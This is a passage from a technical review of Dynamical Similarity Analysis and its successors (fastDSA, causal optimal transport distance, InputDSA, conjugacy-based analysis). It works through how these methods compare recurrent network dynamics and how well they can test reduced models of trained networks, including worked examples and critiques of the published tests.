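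The next test used a ring attractor network of 100 to 250 neurons, in which a bump of activity moves around a ring at a roughly constant speed. Ostrow and colleagues passed the simulated activity s through the function

1/(1 + e^(−βs)),

and increased β from 0.1 to 4. This narrowed the bump and bent a nearly flat ring into many dimensions without changing its topology. With 10 delays and rank 1,000, the angular DSA distance from the least deformed ring stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance grew.

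DSA was thus largely insensitive to this distortion, but the test is easier than comparing two separately trained networks because the deformation changed only the readout and left the ring model's dynamics the same. The distances never reached zero, which Ostrow and colleagues attribute to errors in the fit or the search, so a score of 0.1 in this setting is compatible with identical dynamics.

In the last ring test, they cut the ring open by removing c neurons from one end. If each neuron connects to others up to a distance l, the parameter α = 1 − c/l equals 1 for an intact ring and 0 when no connections span the gap. Every value below 1 gives a line rather than a ring. With 10 delays and rank 100, the distance from the network at α = 0 stayed near zero until α reached about 0.9, rather than exactly 1, and then jumped almost to π/2.

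By the strict topological standard, a network at α = 0.95 is still a line, so a large distance from the line at α = 0 is a false mismatch. Ostrow and colleagues had expected an early jump because the data are noisy. The activity may also resemble that of a ring because connections still span most of a small gap. For a reduced model, DSA can therefore detect a large change in the attractor but cannot locate exactly where its topology changes.

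### Networks that learn a task in parts

A harder test is whether DSA can rank networks by how much of a mechanism they share. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, built such a test from a compound task in which a network sees two noisy stimuli, waits, and then chooses the weaker one. The simpler tasks are choosing the stronger stimulus, choosing the weaker one, and choosing the stronger one after a delay. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo had found that networks solve such compound tasks by combining dynamics they learned for the component tasks.

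Guilhot and colleagues trained one group of networks directly on the compound task. They trained other groups on some or all of the simpler tasks first, then trained only the input weights on the compound task. A final group had no training. Each group had 72 networks that varied in architecture, size and training settings, and each comparison used two networks with the same settings.

Networks that had learned all the parts were expected to be most similar to directly trained networks, less similar to networks that had learned some parts, and least similar to untrained networks. DSA gave this order, with median distances of 0.271, 0.341, and 0.600, respectively. Neither Procrustes nor centred kernel alignment (CKA), another geometric measure, found significant differences between the groups.

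The difference between learning all the parts and learning only some of them is less secure than the overall order suggests. When Guilhot and colleagues analysed the architectures separately, this difference was barely significant in gated networks and not significant in plain recurrent ones. DSA also distinguished between networks that shared none, some or all of their tasks, but not between different degrees of partial overlap. A candidate reduction with a lower DSA distance may therefore be better in a broad sense, but the score does not measure what fraction of the mechanism the reduction captures.

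DSA distance was also only weakly related to behaviour. Across 3,456 pairs of networks at different stages of training, pairs with larger DSA distances tended to differ more in accuracy, but this relation explained only about 12% of the variation. Pairs with equal accuracy could still have a large DSA distance. This is not necessarily an error, since networks with equal accuracy can have different dynamics, but it makes DSA distance a poor predictor of how well a reduced model will perform.

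The same test gave an ambiguous result for Mamba, a more recent type of sequence model. Under DSA, untrained Mamba networks and those that had learned all the parts did not differ significantly in their distance to the directly trained group, but under both geometric measures they did. Networks that had learned only some of the parts did differ significantly from untrained ones under DSA. The networks farthest from the directly trained group were those that had learned the compound task through their input weights alone. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that training Mamba on simple tasks changes its output layers and leaves its internal dynamics mostly unchanged. That may be right, but a change in dynamics that DSA failed to detect would give the same result.

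Other researchers use DSA to sort networks before studying them individually. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) maps trained networks in two dimensions, based on the DSA distances between them. Only some of those networks had learned to represent information in the phase of an oscillation. Such a map can show which networks to examine, but identifying the mechanism in each group still requires analyzing fixed points or frequencies, or testing the networks directly.

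### Speed, noise and failed searches

Comparing many networks with DSA is slow. Ostrow and colleagues report that one comparison takes between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor. Their 240 flip-flop networks form 28,680 pairs. Comparing these in sequence would take about ten days at 30 seconds each.

*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduced fastDSA to reduce this computation. It chooses the rank automatically and uses faster methods to search for C. In the ring tests, it gave results similar to DSA's and ran at least 15 times faster, although the paper also gives figures of 100 and 150 times. The slowest part of the original search is restoring C to an exact rotation after every update. The "landing" version of fastDSA instead lets C become slightly non-orthogonal and continually pulls it back.

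Finding the right answer matters more than speed. To test how reliably each method does this, Behrad and colleagues created pairs of matrices that were exact rotations of each other, so the true distance was zero, and counted how often each method returned a value below 0.001. Two of the three fastDSA methods became unreliable once the matrices were larger than 2 × 2. The landing method found the correct answer much more often and also did better than the original DSA search. A failed search can therefore produce a positive distance even when the true distance is zero.

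The matrices in this test were symmetric, which makes the correct answer easy to calculate. The distance between two symmetric matrices is the distance between their sorted lists of eigenvalues. Matrices fitted to recurrent networks are usually not symmetric, so good performance here does not guarantee that the search will succeed on real data.

This fact also affects another of their tests, which compares two systems with the same eigenvalues at their fixed point but different eigenvectors. With 0 < α < β, the Jacobians there are

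(−α, 0; 0, −β) and (−μ, κ; κ, −μ),

where μ = (α + β)/2 and κ = (β − α)/2, and a semicolon separates the rows. FastDSA distinguished the systems, and Behrad and colleagues credit its sensitivity to eigenvectors. But both Jacobians are symmetric, and a 45° rotation turns one into the other, so the DSA distance between the linear parts is zero. The difference must come from somewhere else, such as the systems' different nonlinear terms. The test does show that fastDSA can detect a subtle difference, but not that it detects this one.

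The evidence on noise is stronger. Behrad and colleagues repeated the ring-cutting test with four levels of measurement noise, down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.6. FastDSA detected the change from line to ring at every level, while a faster alternative that compares only eigenvalues became much less sensitive. But the automatically chosen rank varied between 29 and 174 across these levels, so scores from clean and noisy recordings are not directly comparable.

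### How the settings change the score

The rank r sets how many directions enter the comparison. The fit loses real dynamics if r is too low and includes noise if it is too high. FastDSA keeps the singular values above a threshold based on their median and uses the larger of the two systems' ranks for both. In tests on the chaotic Lorenz system, Behrad and colleagues found that prediction error rose sharply when the rank was too low but only slightly when it was somewhat too high.

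That rule is less suitable for comparing a network with its reduced model, because the model may have far fewer real directions. Using the network's rank forces the model's matrix to describe noise, while using the model's rank may remove real parts of the network. Computing the distance at both ranks is therefore useful. If the two match only at the lower rank, the difference lies in components that the model leaves out, and one can check whether those components affect the behaviour of interest.

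A score can be wrong even if it stays constant as the rank increases. Godara and colleagues compared a simple contracting system with a smoothly relabelled copy of it. The DSA distance stayed well above zero and barely changed between ranks 5 and 99, because the singular value decomposition produced different coordinates for each system.

The number and spacing of delays are harder to choose. Behrad and colleagues tested several selection methods and found none that was reliable across variables and recording lengths. Choosing the settings that predicted most accurately often meant using the largest number of delays available. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays spaced six steps apart, chosen because these settings performed best in an earlier test on simulated attractors. DSA's slight advantage over the geometric measures in that earlier test therefore comes partly from tuning, although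 the settings were already fixed for the compound-task test. The delays also span almost all of a 200-step trial, so each trial yields at most eight stacked vectors, and each vector describes nearly the whole trial instead of a brief piece of it.

The recording interval determines which time scales affect the distance. A component with time constant T, recorded every Δ steps, has the eigenvalue e^(−Δ/T). The table gives the DSA distance between two one-variable systems, computed without delays and at rank 1.

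| Time constants of the two systems | Recording every step | Every 10th step | Every 100th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 steps | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.00 |
| 100 and 1,000 steps | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.54 |

At the shortest recording interval, a tenfold difference in memory duration contributes far less to the distance than a twofold difference in a brief transient. A reduced model could therefore reproduce a memory network's transients, lose its memory much too soon and still have a low distance from the network. Recording at intervals close to the length of the task's delay makes the difference in memory clear.

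The choice of trajectories matters as much as these settings. Undisturbed recordings of the two circular motions in the first section yield the same matrix and a DSA distance of zero. If one adds small pushes away from the circle and records every 0.1 time units, the system with the limit cycle gains an eigenvalue of 0.82, because its radius returns to the circle at a rate of 2, while the other system gains an eigenvalue of 1. Ostrow and colleagues also note that small amounts of noise help DSA by showing how a system responds to disturbances. With a trained network and a decoder, one can apply matching pushes to the network and its reduced model.

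### Building a baseline

Because identical dynamics rarely give a distance of exactly zero, a DSA score is difficult to interpret by itself. When Guilhot and colleagues compared noisy copies of the same attractor, DSA changed less with the noise level than Procrustes or CKA did, but its values were the farthest from zero. They suggest that it may need normalising. Repeated fits of the same network provide a practical reference:

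1. Check that each fitted matrix predicts new trajectories, over several steps as well as one. In a memory network, the next state is usually almost the same as the current one, so even a poor matrix can have a small one-step error.
2. Apply a random rotation to the network's matrix and run the search on the original and rotated versions. The true distance is zero, so the result measures the error of the search.
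3. Record the network several times from different starting states and with different noise. Fit a matrix to each recording and compute the distances between them. These distances show how much the score varies when the mechanism is the same.
4. Compute the distance between the network and the reduced model in the same way, with equally long recordings and the same settings.
5. Repeat the comparison with systems that are known to be wrong, such as an untrained network or a copy whose weights one has changed just enough to destroy the memory.

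A one-variable calculation shows how much data the third step may require. Suppose the network is x(t + 1) = 0.99x(t) plus random noise, and we estimate the coefficient from T steps. The standard error is about √((1 − 0.99²)/T). The typical difference between two independent estimates is √2 times larger, which is 0.006 for 1,000 steps and 0.002 for 10,000. A reduced model with a coefficient of 0.999 has a memory ten times longer, but its coefficient differs from the network's by only 0.009. With 1,000 steps, this difference is hard to distinguish from variation between recordings of the same network, but with 10,000 it is fairly clear.

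The deliberately damaged copies are essential because a model can fall within the network's own range of variation when the test is insensitive. Suppose repeated recordings of the network are 0.08 to 0.12 apart, and the reduced model is 0.11 from the network, which is within that range. If a copy of the network that has lost its memory is also 0.11 from the network, DSA with these settings cannot show whether the model keeps the memory. One then has to change the recording interval, add pushes, or test the stored states directly.

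## Separating recurrent dynamics from inputs: three networks with the same average activity

A network's activity depends on both its input and its recurrent connections. A strong input to a network whose activity decays quickly can produce the same activity as a weak input to one whose activity decays slowly. A reduced model can therefore match a network's activity while using recurrent dynamics to produce what comes from the input in the original network, or the reverse.

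Galgali, Sahani and Mante constructed an example in 2023, using three small noisy networks that choose between two options. Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on the following versions:

| Network | Recurrent dynamics | Behaviour without input |
|---|---|---|
| Bistable pair | x₁' = ax₁³ + bx₁, x₂' = cx₂, with a from −5 to −3, b from 4 to 7, c from −4 to −2 | leaves the unstable point at 0 for one of two stable states |
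| Line attractor | x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = −x₂ | rests anywhere on the line x₂ = 0 |
| Single stable point | x₁' = −0.5x₁, x₂' = −x₂ | returns to 0 |

The bistable network receives a constant input of 0.1 or −0.1, which pushes it towards one choice or the other. For the other two networks, Ostrow and colleagues computed a new input at every time step to make their average trajectories match the bistable network's. Let x̄(t) be a network's average activity over trials, m(t) the bistable network's average, A the matrix of the network's recurrent dynamics and Δ = 0.01 the length of a step. The input is then

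u(t) = −A x̄(t) + (m(t + Δ) − x̄(t))/Δ.

The first term cancels the effect of the recurrent dynamics on the average, and the rest moves the average to its next target. This works for any matrix A, so the averages contain no information about which network produced them.

### Why trial averages cannot validate a model fitted to them

Suppose a network's average activity rises steadily, with m(t) = 0.1t, and consider three one-variable models of it:

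m(t + 1) = m(t) + 0.1
m(t + 1) = 0.8m(t) + 0.1 + 0.02t
m(t + 1) = 1.2m(t) + 0.1 − 0.02t

All three networks reproduce the rise in average activity exactly. The first adds up a constant input, the second loses a fifth of its activity at every step but receives a growing input, and the third amplifies its activity while its input falls. Averaging a new set of trials from the same condition would not distinguish them, because all three predict the same average.

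Knowing the input would show which model is correct. If the network received a constant input of 0.1, only the first model is correct. With a trained network, the input is always known, so the problem arises mainly with reduced models whose input can be freely adjusted. Such a model can fit any average trajectory, whatever its recurrent dynamics.

### What the fluctuations reveal

Individual trials differ from the average because of noise. Let d(t) be the difference between one trial and the average. Every trial in a condition receives the same u(t), so in the two linear networks the input cancels when one subtracts the average:

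d(t + Δ) = (I + ΔA) d(t) + noise.

The deviations therefore follow the recurrent dynamics alone. The bistable network is nonlinear, so the Jacobian that governs a small deviation varies with the network's current state. The next table shows how a small deviation in x₁ changes over 0.2 time units without further noise, with a = −4 and b = 5.5 for the bistable network.

| Network | Size of the deviation afterwards |
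|---|---|
| Bistable pair, near the starting point | 3.0 times as large |
| Bistable pair, near either choice | 0.11 times as large |
| Line attractor | unchanged |
| Single stable point | 0.90 times as large |

Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each class, with 200 noisy trajectories per network, and fitted DSA matrices of rank 50 with 100 delays. The three classes formed separate groups under DSA but not under Procrustes analysis, which compared the average trajectories.

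This result shows that DSA can use the information in the fluctuations. However, Ostrow and colleagues list random parameter ranges only for the bistable class. If the other two classes each had a single fixed matrix, they were easier to separate than trained networks, which vary within a class. The comparison also applies DSA to single trials but Procrustes to averages, so DSA receives information that Procrustes does not.

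### Matching the size of the fluctuations as well

The size of the fluctuations at each moment provides one way to compare noisy systems. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* (2024) does this with stochastic shape distance (SSD), which compares the averages and the covariances at each time step. The covariance P(t) of a linear network follows

P(t + 1) = A P(t) Aᵀ + S(t),

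where S(t) is the covariance of the noise that enters at that step. The input does not appear, but the noise does, so one can hide a difference in A by adjusting S.

Networks with the same average activity can have different recurrent dynamics. In the one-variable network x(t + 1) = ax(t) + δw(t), where w is random noise of variance 1, setting δ² = 1 − a² keeps the variance of x at 1 for every a. After one step, 10% of a deviation remains if a = 0.1, and 90% remains if a = 0.9. These two networks have the same average and variance at all times, but differ in the correlation between successive steps, which equals a.

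In *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances* (2024), Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues applied this idea to the three decision networks. They tuned the noise as well as the input so that the networks had identical averages and covariances at each step. Neither Procrustes nor SSD could then distinguish the networks.

Noise can add variance but not remove it, so a line attractor cannot reproduce the activity of a network whose trials converge along the direction of the line. If the original network's trials converge in this way under a shared input, a reduced model that only adds up its input in that direction must be wrong.

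### Causal optimal transport distance

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues proposed a distance that includes correlations across time. An optimal transport distance measures how far, on average, one must move one system's trajectories to turn them into another's, using the best possible pairing. In the causal version, the pairing at each moment can depend on the past but not on the future.

For N variables recorded over T steps, one stacks each trajectory into a single vector of length NT and computes the NT × NT covariance matrix C. One then writes C = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The matrix L describes how to generate the fluctuations from independent noise, and its zeros ensure that noise at a later step never affects activity at an earlier one. The squared distance between systems x and y is the minimum of

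(2 − α) Σₜ ‖mₓ(t) − Q m_y(t)‖² + α ‖Lₓ − Q̂ L_y R‖².

Here mₓ and m_y are the average trajectories. Q is a rotation or reflection of the N variables, and Q̂ applies Q at every step. R rotates or reflects the noise within each step, but cannot exchange noise between steps. The weight α ranges from 0, which compares only averages, to 2, which compares only fluctuations.

For two steps of the one-variable network above, L has rows (1, 0) and (a, √(1 − a²)). The second row is (0.1, 0.995) for a = 0.1 and (0.9, 0.436) for a = 0.9. At α = 1 the distance between these two networks is 0.98, although their averages and variances are the same.

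The restriction on time matters when one system reveals its future earlier than another. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues compare a neuron whose activity ramps up with one that is silent until the last step:

- The ramping neuron has a small random activity at step 1, with standard deviation ε, and multiplies it by σ/ε at step 2.
- The silent neuron has activity 0 at step 1 and a fresh random value with standard deviation σ at step 2.

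Ordinary optimal transport can pair trials that end at the same value, so the distance is ε. Causal pairing does not allow this, because the ramping neuron's final value is fixed at step 1, when the silent neuron's is not yet determined. The two final values are therefore independent, with a mean squared difference of 2σ², which gives a distance of √(2σ² + ε²). Nejatbakhsh and colleagues report √(σ² + ε²), but the matrix L they use for the ramping neuron does not reproduce its covariance. With σ = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary distance is 0.5 and the causal distance is 2.18, compared with 1.58 from their formula.

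A similar difference can arise when a reduced model keeps only the output. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues simulated a two-variable system in which activity builds up along a preparatory direction and then rotates into an output direction. They compared it with a one-variable system that contained only a noisy copy of the output. As they made the preparatory activity smaller, the Procrustes distance and SSD between the systems fell to zero, but the causal distance and DSA levelled off because even weak preparatory activity predicts the later output. Discarding a low-variance direction can thus remove the signal that determines what the network does next.

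The causal distance separated all three decision networks, which had matched averages and covariances. DSA did too, but only with suitable settings. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tried a grid of delays and ranks and found that some combinations failed. They used the best combination for the main comparison, but choosing settings this way requires already knowing the right answer.

The causal distance also has drawbacks for testing a reduced model. It changes with the noise level even when the recurrent dynamics stay the same. In one-variable networks with a = 0.3 and five noise levels, the causal distance and SSD separated the levels, while DSA did not. The network and the model must therefore have equivalent noise, or the causal distance can falsely indicate that their recurrent dynamics differ. Setting α = 2 removes the averages, but in a nonlinear network the input still affects the fluctuations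 by moving the state to regions with different Jacobians.

Estimating the covariance matrix also requires a lot of data. For 100 units and 200 time steps, the matrix has about 200 million distinct entries. Reducing the activity to ten variables and 50 steps leaves about 125,000. As with DSA, comparing the reduced model with the encoded activity E(x) is therefore more practical than comparing it with all the units. The method uses only averages and covariances, so it can miss other differences in the shape of the distribution, such as whether trials split into two groups.

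### The same recurrent dynamics under different inputs

The opposite error occurs when two identical networks receive different inputs and appear to have different dynamics. Suppose a network follows

x(t + 1) = ax(t) + u(t), with u(t + 1) = cu(t) + noise.

The number a describes the network's own memory, and c describes how slowly its input changes. Predicting x(t + 1) from x(t) alone gives a fitted coefficient that approaches (a + c)/(1 + ac) as the recording gets longer. For a = 0.5, this limit is 0.5 if the input is uncorrelated noise (c = 0) and 0.97 if the input changes slowly (c = 0.9). The same network appears to have a time constant of 1.4 steps in one recording and 28 in the other. At rank 1 without delays, the DSA distance between the two recordings would be 0.47.

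Adding delays does not solve the problem, because the formula for the activity is symmetric in a and c. A network with a = 0.5 and an input with c = 0.9 produces activity with exactly the same statistics as a network with a = 0.9 and an input with c = 0.5. Comparing activity alone will therefore give a false match between a network with a short memory and one with a long memory. Subtracting the trial average does not help either if the input varies in this way from trial to trial. But if u is also recorded, a can be recovered by regressing x(t + 1) on both x(t) and u(t).

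### How InputDSA separates the two

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extend DSA by including the recorded input in the fit. They released the method in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It describes each system by

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t),

where A contains the recurrent dynamics, B the effect of the input on the state, and y the recorded activity, usually after a nonlinear expansion or delay embedding.

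If one records every relevant variable, ordinary regression can estimate A and B directly. This is dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc). With partial recordings, DMDc mixes the two matrices. An input can reach an unrecorded unit first and affect the recorded ones a step later, and the regression then counts this delayed effect as part of B although it passed through the recurrent connections. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues use a subspace method from control theory:

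1. Divide the recording at each moment into past and future, and stack several steps of inputs and outputs from each.
2. Remove from the future outputs whatever the future inputs explain.
3. Predict the remainder from past inputs and outputs. Noise that the past cannot predict drops out here.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition to this prediction and keep its main directions, which give an estimate of the hidden state x at each time.
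5. Regress the next state on the current state and input to obtain A and B.

They then compare the systems through their controllability matrices,

K = (B, AB, A²B, …, A^(T−1)B).

The first block is the immediate effect of a brief input, the next is what remains of it one step later, and so on. The joint InputDSA score is the minimum of ‖QK₁ − K₂‖² over all rotations and reflections Q. Unlike the search in DSA, this problem has a direct solution, so the comparison is fast and can't get stuck at a wrong answer. With the best Q, one can also calculate two separate scores:

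state score = ‖QA₁Qᵀ − A₂‖²
input score = ‖QB₁ − B₂‖².

One can instead choose Q to minimise the state score alone, which is the original DSA comparison applied to a better estimate of A.

The joint score can miss differences in parts of the system that the input does not reach. Suppose A₁ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.5, A₂ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.99, and the input enters only the first variable in both. The controllability matrices are identical, so the joint score is zero, even though the second variable decays much more slowly in the second system. The state score of 0.24 detects this difference, provided that noise or varied starting states made the second variable active enough to fit.

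### Tests with known answers

Huang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated nonlinear systems, one for each combination of two recurrent matrices and two input matrices. Any two systems therefore shared their recurrent dynamics, their input effects or neither. Each system had 20 variables, and the researchers recorded two of them for 5,000 steps. They ran each system four times with different random inputs and measured how well the distances between the 16 recordings separated them into groups. The silhouette score in the table is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones.

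| Fitting method | Grouping by recurrent dynamics | Grouping by input effects |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, input not included | 0.60 | not available |
| DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace method | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores are for one random example, but the subspace method also performed best across 100 repetitions. When Huang and colleagues enlarged the systems to as many as 1,000 variables while still recording only two, every method gradually got worse at grouping them by recurrent dynamics. The subspace method still grouped them reliably by input effects, while DMDc did so poorly at every size.

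The test is easier in two ways than judging a reduced model. The alternative matrices were independent random draws, so they differed much more than a network and a nearly correct reduction would. All the inputs were also smoothed random noise of the same kind, which may be why DSA did fairly well without using them. Driving two identical systems, one with fast inputs and the other with slow inputs, would have been a harder test for false mismatches.

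### When the input is known only approximately

To test the effect of inaccurate inputs, Huang and colleagues distorted the recorded input in ten ways, including adding noise, smoothing and removing some channels. They correlated the resulting distances with those from the true input. The correlations generally stayed above 0.75 until the variance of the error was about as large as that of the input. The state score was the most robust, followed by the joint score and then the input score.

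They also replaced the input altogether in recurrent networks trained to control reaching movements. Across 20 stages of training and ten runs, they substituted variables such as the network's actions or the arm's position. The state distances still correlated strongly with the originals, even when the substitute was random noise. The input distances correlated well with the originals only when the substitute was related to the true input, and actions combined with position worked well.

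The success of random noise does not show that the input can be ignored. Random numbers cannot correct for an input's effects, so the state distances in this example probably depended little on that correction. In the network with a = 0.5 and c = 0.9, replacing u with unrelated noise would again give the wrong coefficient, 0.97.

### Trained agents and recordings from rats

Huang and colleagues next compared networks trained to find the source of an odour in simulated wind. From 15 agents, they selected the best five, which succeeded in 20–65% of episodes, and five that never succeeded. The effects of inputs were similar among the successful agents and different from those in the unsuccessful ones, but the two groups' recurrent dynamics did not differ significantly. Inputs also affected more dimensions of the state in the successful agents.

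Part of this difference may come from the inputs. An agent that follows the odour receives different signals from one that wanders away, and the fitted matrices of a nonlinear network depend on which states the network visits. Replaying the same input sequences to all ten networks would remove the difference in inputs.

A fit can change substantially within one task, as recordings from rats show. The rats heard clicks on both sides and turned towards the side with more. Huang and colleagues fitted the neural activity separately before and after the estimated moment of decision, using the click counts as inputs. After that moment, a measure of how strongly inputs could move the state fell by a median of 48%, and the recurrent activity decayed more slowly. Fitting one pair of matrices to the whole trial would obscure these changes, so a network and its reduction should be compared separately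 in each period.

*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) examines 100 networks with fixed recurrent connections, used to control simulated bodies. The subspace method's fit was unstable and gave joint distances above 10⁶, so the analysis used ordinary DMDc instead. DMDc is also a sensible first choice for a trained network, where one can record every unit. The study found no significant relation between how similarly two networks were wired and how similar their recurrent dynamics were.

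### Which inputs the network and its reduction should receive

Both systems should receive the same external input, but it has to enter the reduced model through the encoder. If the input adds Bu to the network's velocity and the encoder is E, it should add ∂E(x)Bu to the velocity of the reduced model. The two-variable network from the first section shows why. Suppose an input s enters only its fast variable:

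x' = −0.1x + by
y' = −5y + s.

The correct encoder is z = x + by/4.9, so the reduced equation is z' = −0.1z + (b/4.9)s. With b = 4.9 and s = 1, both the encoded network and the model settle at z = 10. If we left out the input because the model has no variable y, the model would stay at 0 and a correct recurrent equation would look wrong.

The input map should stay fixed during the test. If a researcher fits it again for each condition, or lets the model have its own time-varying input, good agreement may say as little as the matched averages of the three decision networks. A fair test would include:

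- **New task inputs.** Both systems receive sequences that played no part in fitting the model, with the same cues, strengths and timing.
- **Varied random inputs.** These should change independently of the network's state and excite every input channel. If the input is always −0.4x, for example, x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) looks exactly like x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t), and no regression can separate the recurrent dynamics from the input.
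- **Matched noise and pushes.** One adds a small disturbance to the network and its encoded version to the model, then repeats both runs without the disturbance but with the same noise. The difference between the runs shows how each system responds.
- **Constant inputs at several levels.** InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the state, so it may fit poorly when a cue changes the recurrent dynamics, as in the decision network whose input moves an unstable point. In that case, one should hold the cue constant and compare the recurrent dynamics separately at each level.

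## The same system in other coordinates: where operator comparison fails

In July 2026, Godara and colleagues argued that a DSA score does not reliably show whether two systems are conjugate. Conjugate systems can have a large DSA distance, because the correct alignment between their matrices is often not a rotation or reflection, and systems that are not conjugate can have a distance of zero. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, which compares artificial networks with activity in the cortex, interprets a low DSA score as evidence that two systems are nearly conjugate.

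### The alignment that a relabelling requires

Let f and g now be the step maps of two systems, and F and G the matrices fitted to them. To fit F, one chooses a list of functions of the first system's state and stacks them in a vector Φ(x). Ψ(y) is a similar list for the second system. If the lists are rich enough, then

Φ(f(x)) = FΦ(x) and Ψ(g(y)) = GΨ(y).

Suppose the systems are conjugate, so that a relabelling h satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). Evaluating Ψ at the relabelled state gives new functions of x, which we can write as combinations of the functions in Φ:

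Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x).

The relation between the two fitted matrices then follows in one line:

GPΦ(x) = GΨ(h(x)) = Ψ(g(h(x))) = Ψ(h(f(x))) = PΦ(f(x)) = PFΦ(x).

This holds for every x, so PF = GP. If P is invertible, G = PFP⁻¹, which has the same form as the alignment in DSA, with P in place of the rotation or reflection.

We cannot choose P freely, because h determines it. Suppose both lists contain a variable and its square, and h doubles the variable. P is then diagonal with entries 2 and 4. A diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 5 is also invertible, but no relabelling produces it, because doubling a number always quadruples its square.

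Some rotations and reflections fail the same test. Godara and colleagues give an example with two functions on the interval from −1 to 1, a constant and a multiple of x. Swapping the two is a reflection, so DSA allows it. But relabelling the states always leaves a constant function constant, so it can't turn the constant into a multiple of x.

### When the alignment is a rotation or reflection

Whether P is orthogonal depends on how the states are distributed. Suppose the functions in each list are orthonormal, meaning that the square of each function has an average of 1 and the product of any two different functions has an average of 0. If the lists are also complete, P is orthogonal exactly when h maps the distribution used for the first system's averages onto the one used for the second's. If both distributions are uniform, h must not stretch or compress volume anywhere. The reflection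 x → −x meets this condition, but x → 2x does not.

DSA partly avoids this problem because it rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, which makes the distribution of recorded states the relevant one. If both systems start from corresponding states, h maps one set of recorded states onto the other. P is then orthogonal as long as the relabelling also turns the functions that one fit retains into combinations of those that the other retains. A linear relabelling can do this, but a nonlinear one usually doesn't when the fits have finite rank.

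### A false mismatch worked by hand

Consider two linear systems with the step matrices

A = (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) and B = (0.9, 1; 0, 0.5).

With H = (1, −2.5; 0, 1), B equals HAH⁻¹. The change of coordinates y = Hx therefore turns every trajectory of the first system into a trajectory of the second, so the two systems are smoothly conjugate.

Rotating or reflecting a matrix does not change its norm. The norm of A is √1.06 = 1.030 and the norm of B is √2.06 = 1.435, so the DSA distance between them is at least 0.405 under any alignment. The exact minimum is 0.854.

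However, a user may want to detect this difference. Under A, every state shrinks by at least 10% per step. Under B, the state (0, 1) moves to (1, 0.5), then (1.4, 0.25), then (1.51, 0.125). Its length grows from 1 to 1.52 in three steps before decaying, because the eigenvectors of B are only 22° apart. *Transient growth*, a set of notes on the stability of fluids, attributes such temporary growth to non-normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular. *A minimization principle for the description of time-dependent modes* (2015) notes that, for this reason, eigenvalues do not predict how disturbances evolve in the short term in some flows.

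In a recurrent network, temporary growth in activity can push an output over a threshold or amplify noise. A reduced model without this growth could then give the wrong answer, even if it is conjugate to the network. When this growth matters, the change of coordinates between the two systems must also preserve the size of the activity, which conjugacy alone does not require.

DSA does not reliably test this stricter relation either, because its rescaling step changes the matrices. If the two recordings contain the same trajectories in the two coordinate systems, rescaling removes the difference between A and B, and the distance is zero. If each system receives its own random noise, equally strong in both variables, the distance without delays is about 0.25. It is more reliable to check for amplification directly, by giving the network and the decoded model the same small push and comparing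 their largest responses.

Ostrow and colleagues had already noted that C can range over all invertible matrices if one only wants to identify conjugacy, although DSA is then no longer a proper distance. This would give A and B a distance of zero, but it can also produce false matches. For example, (0.9, 0; 0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1; 0, 0.9) are not conjugate, and only the second can temporarily amplify activity. But stretching one axis of the second system by a factor of k shrinks its off-diagonal entry to 1/k, so a large enough k brings the distance as close to zero as one likes.

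### Two random shifts with equivalent operators

The false match that Godara and colleagues describe persists even with perfect, infinite operators. The Bernoulli shifts on two and three symbols are an example. In the first system, a state is a sequence of coin tosses that extends endlessly in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. The second system is the same, except that its sequences are rolls of a fair three-sided die.

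To see why their Koopman operators match, we can write heads as 1 and tails as −1, and take the product of the symbols at places 0 and 3. Each step shifts both places by one, to 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, and so on, which gives a chain of functions. Other patterns of places give other chains, and functions from different chains are uncorrelated. Together with the constant function, which never changes, these chains describe the operator completely.

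The die needs two functions per place instead of one, but its operator also consists of a constant and countably infinitely many chains. Pairing the chains one to one gives a unitary alignment that matches the operators exactly. Unitary operators generalize orthogonal matrices to complex numbers and infinite dimensions.

The systems are nevertheless not conjugate. A sequence returns to itself after n steps if it repeats a block of n symbols, so there are 2ⁿ such sequences of coin tosses and 3ⁿ of die rolls. For n = 1, the coin system has two fixed points and the die system has three. A conjugacy would have to pair these points one to one, which is impossible.

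This example proves that false matches can occur, but it does not show how common they are in practice. The shifts reveal a new random symbol at every step, whereas a typical memory network settles near a few states. In both cases, one should count fixed points and limit cycles separately, in the network and in the reduced model, because operators can match even when the numbers of periodic states differ.

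### Restricting the search to real relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), which considers only alignments that come from a relabelling:

1. Choose a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers.
2. For each θ, use least squares to find the matrix P_θ for which P_θΦ(x) is closest to Ψ(h_θ(x)) over a sample of states.
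3. Compute ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖ and take the smallest value over all θ.

The matrices F and G can have different sizes, which is useful for reduced models. Godara and colleagues define the score for invertible relabellings, but the derivation of PF = GP never uses the inverse of h. An encoder can therefore replace h, and the residual then measures how badly the encoder violates the encoder condition from the first section.

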